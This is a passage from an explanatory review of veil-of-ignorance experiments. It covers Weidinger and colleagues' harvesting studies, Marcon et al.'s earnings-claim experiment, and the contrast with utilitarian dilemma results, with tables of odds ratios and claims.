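The table reports odds ratios, so a figure of 2.6 means that the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 2.6 times as high behind the veil. That would raise a 50 per cent share to 72 per cent. The estimates take account of the control group's known positions, so they do not convert exactly into overall shares. Behind the veil, a majority chose to help the worst-off.

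| Study | People analysed | What was different | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 776 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 707 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 213 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 196 | Principles labelled only A and B, with bar charts | No significant effect |

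The two largest studies found an effect of a little over 2, and the first study's much larger figure is probably an overestimate. The fifth study suggests that some of the effect depends on wording. A principle that mentions "the most disadvantaged" invites sympathy in a way a bar chart does not. However, that study was small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Did the choice hold?

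After the harvest, Weidinger and colleagues gave everyone a new random field and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The informative participants are those whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new field. The table shows how many of them chose the same principle again in the second study.

| First choice | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their position |
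|---|---|---|
| Help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Maximise the harvest | 29% | 33% |

Some of the gap in the first row would appear even if the veil had changed nobody's mind. In the control group, many of the people who chose to help the worst-off when they were in a poor field were simply helping themselves, and they switched when they moved to a rich field.

A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose some people always help the worst-off, some always maximise the harvest, and the rest follow their own interest whenever they know it. The control group's figures would then imply that about 22 per cent always help the worst-off, 26 per cent always maximise the harvest, and 52 per cent follow their own interest. A majority behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, so at most about 45 per cent of that majority could be people who always do so. Yet 66 per cent kept to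 their choice. At least half of those who chose to maximise the harvest should also have kept to their choice, but only 29 per cent did. The veil therefore seems to have made some people more committed to the worst-off, though this is based on only 96 people.

The first and third studies also found that people were more likely to keep a choice they had made behind the veil, but the fourth and fifth found no significant difference. People lose no money by repeating a choice in a hypothetical round, so even the positive results are weaker evidence than Bjerk's, whose participants gave up real money when they voted against their interests.

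### Fairness or caution?

Weidinger and colleagues asked participants to explain their choice, and raters who did not know each person's group recorded whether the explanation mentioned fairness, equality or equity. In the first study, mentioning any of these predicted choices behind the veil far better than anything else. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 100 per cent, mentions of fairness scored 51.2, stated attitude to risk 6.5, and the two measures of political views 2.5 and 1.0. People mentioned fairness more often behind the veil than in the control group, and the difference was significant in every study except the one with known bots, where it fell just short.

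The researchers conclude that the veil works mainly by prompting thoughts about fairness. But people wrote their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help the most disadvantaged players will readily call that choice fair, whatever led them to it. One participant wrote that, not knowing which field they would get, "I might as well make it more fair for everyone." That could reflect concern for others or a wish to protect themselves in case they got a bad field. In the fifth study, people behind the veil also talked more about fairness but didn't clearly choose differently, so talking about fairness was not enough on its own to change their choices.

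A general question about risk is also not a good test of caution in this task. A lottery control would have been better, and the study in which participants knew the others were bots comes close to one. With no other people in the group, helping the worst-off field can only protect the participant against drawing it. The veil still increased that choice substantially. Some people may have been fair to bots out of habit, since mentions of fairness still predicted choices better than attitude to risk did (29.8 against 8.9 per cent). But the increase is also what one would expect if much of the veil's effect were self-protection.

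### A veil that made some people claim more

Marcon, Francés-Gómez and Faillo (2020), in *Does impartial reasoning matter in economic decisions?*, expected a veil exercise to make people share more, but found no sign that it did. They paired 160 students at the University of Granada and paid them €0.20 for each word they translated into numbers. One member of each pair, chosen at random, had ten minutes and the other had six. Each then claimed a percentage of the pair's total earnings, and a computer randomly picked which of the two claims to carry out.

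Before learning how long they would have to work, half the students spent two minutes considering how the pair should divide the money and stated what they should claim. They knew this answer would not bind them.

| Average claim | Six minutes | Ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No exercise | 74.5% | 77.5% |
| Exercise, stated in advance | 73.5% | 79.5% |
| Exercise, final claim | 74.0% | 85.8% |

Students with ten minutes produced about 63 per cent of the words, so on average both groups were taking from their partners. The exercise made no difference to students with six minutes, but those with ten claimed 8 points more than students with ten minutes who had not done it (p = 0.03), and more than they had stated in advance.

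Some of that increase may be due to chance. The students who later got ten minutes had already stated higher claims than the others when nobody knew who would get the ten minutes, and each version had only 40 students. It is safer to conclude that the exercise did not make the students more generous.

Marcon and colleagues suggest that people who are anonymous and will not meet again have little reason to act on an unenforced thought experiment, and that students used to experiments may have treated the decision like a gamble. They contrast this with studies in which people reached an actual agreement behind the veil. They also write that participants generally recognised a roughly equal split as more justified. This is hard to reconcile with the claims of nearly 80 per cent stated in advance.

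A simpler explanation is that students did not know whether they would have six minutes or ten, but did know that they were claiming money for themselves. A selfish student would claim everything in either case, so not knowing the working time gave such a student no reason to share. In Hörisch's experiment, by contrast, a student who favoured one position might end up in the other.

### Why the results point in different directions

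In *Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, a 2017 conference poster on early versions of the dilemmas, Huang, Greene and Bazerman described their result as "Contrary to the Rawlsian account", while Weidinger and colleagues present theirs as support for Rawls. Both groups of participants could be reasoning in the same way, because they were choosing from different options.

In the footbridge, oxygen and car dilemmas, somebody dies whichever option people choose, so the worst outcome is the same and the maximin rule gives no reason to prefer either. Saving more people makes that outcome less likely, which everyone who wants to live should prefer, however cautious they are. In the ventilator case, the maximin rule even agrees with the utilitarian answer if one compares whole lifespans, since the shortest is 65 years under the utilitarian option and 25 under the other. In these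 dilemmas, the exercise weakened the influence of rules against killing or jumping a queue.

The harvesting task does set the worst-off against the total, but it offers just as few options. Suppose the four fields yield 5, 10, 20 and 25 trees, and the assistant can add 8 trees to each of the two poorest or 12 to each of the two richest. The totals are then 76 and 84 respectively. A person who cares only about their own harvest will choose to help the poorest fields if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is above about 0.4, a mild level of caution. The same person would also choose to save the five on the track. This person is not following maximin, and might prefer a floor constraint if one were offered, as Weidinger and colleagues suggest doing in future.

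Equal odds also favour saving more people in Huang's dilemmas, because the instructions turn numbers of people directly into chances of survival. Rawls's parties would not be given those odds. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno and colleagues (2023) gave people self-driving-car dilemmas with one veil modelled on Rawls and another on Harsanyi's equal odds. Veil reasoning affected moral judgements, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which people received the information. Participants were also less utilitarian when they were themselves involved.

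Lives differ from trees or money because each person either lives or dies, and nobody can be a little better off. A cautious person has a reason to move trees towards the poor fields even if the total falls, but with lives, the only way to reduce one's risk is to have more people survive.

The two aims would conflict in a medical case where one option saves a single patient from death and the other cures a great many people of a mild illness. Maximin requires saving the one patient, while curing the many could produce the higher total. Behind the veil, the first option removes a small chance of dying and the second a large chance of discomfort. Some British participants in the study by Cooper and colleagues refused any policy that carried a one-in-a-million risk of death, which suggests that people behind the veil would not always choose the greater total.
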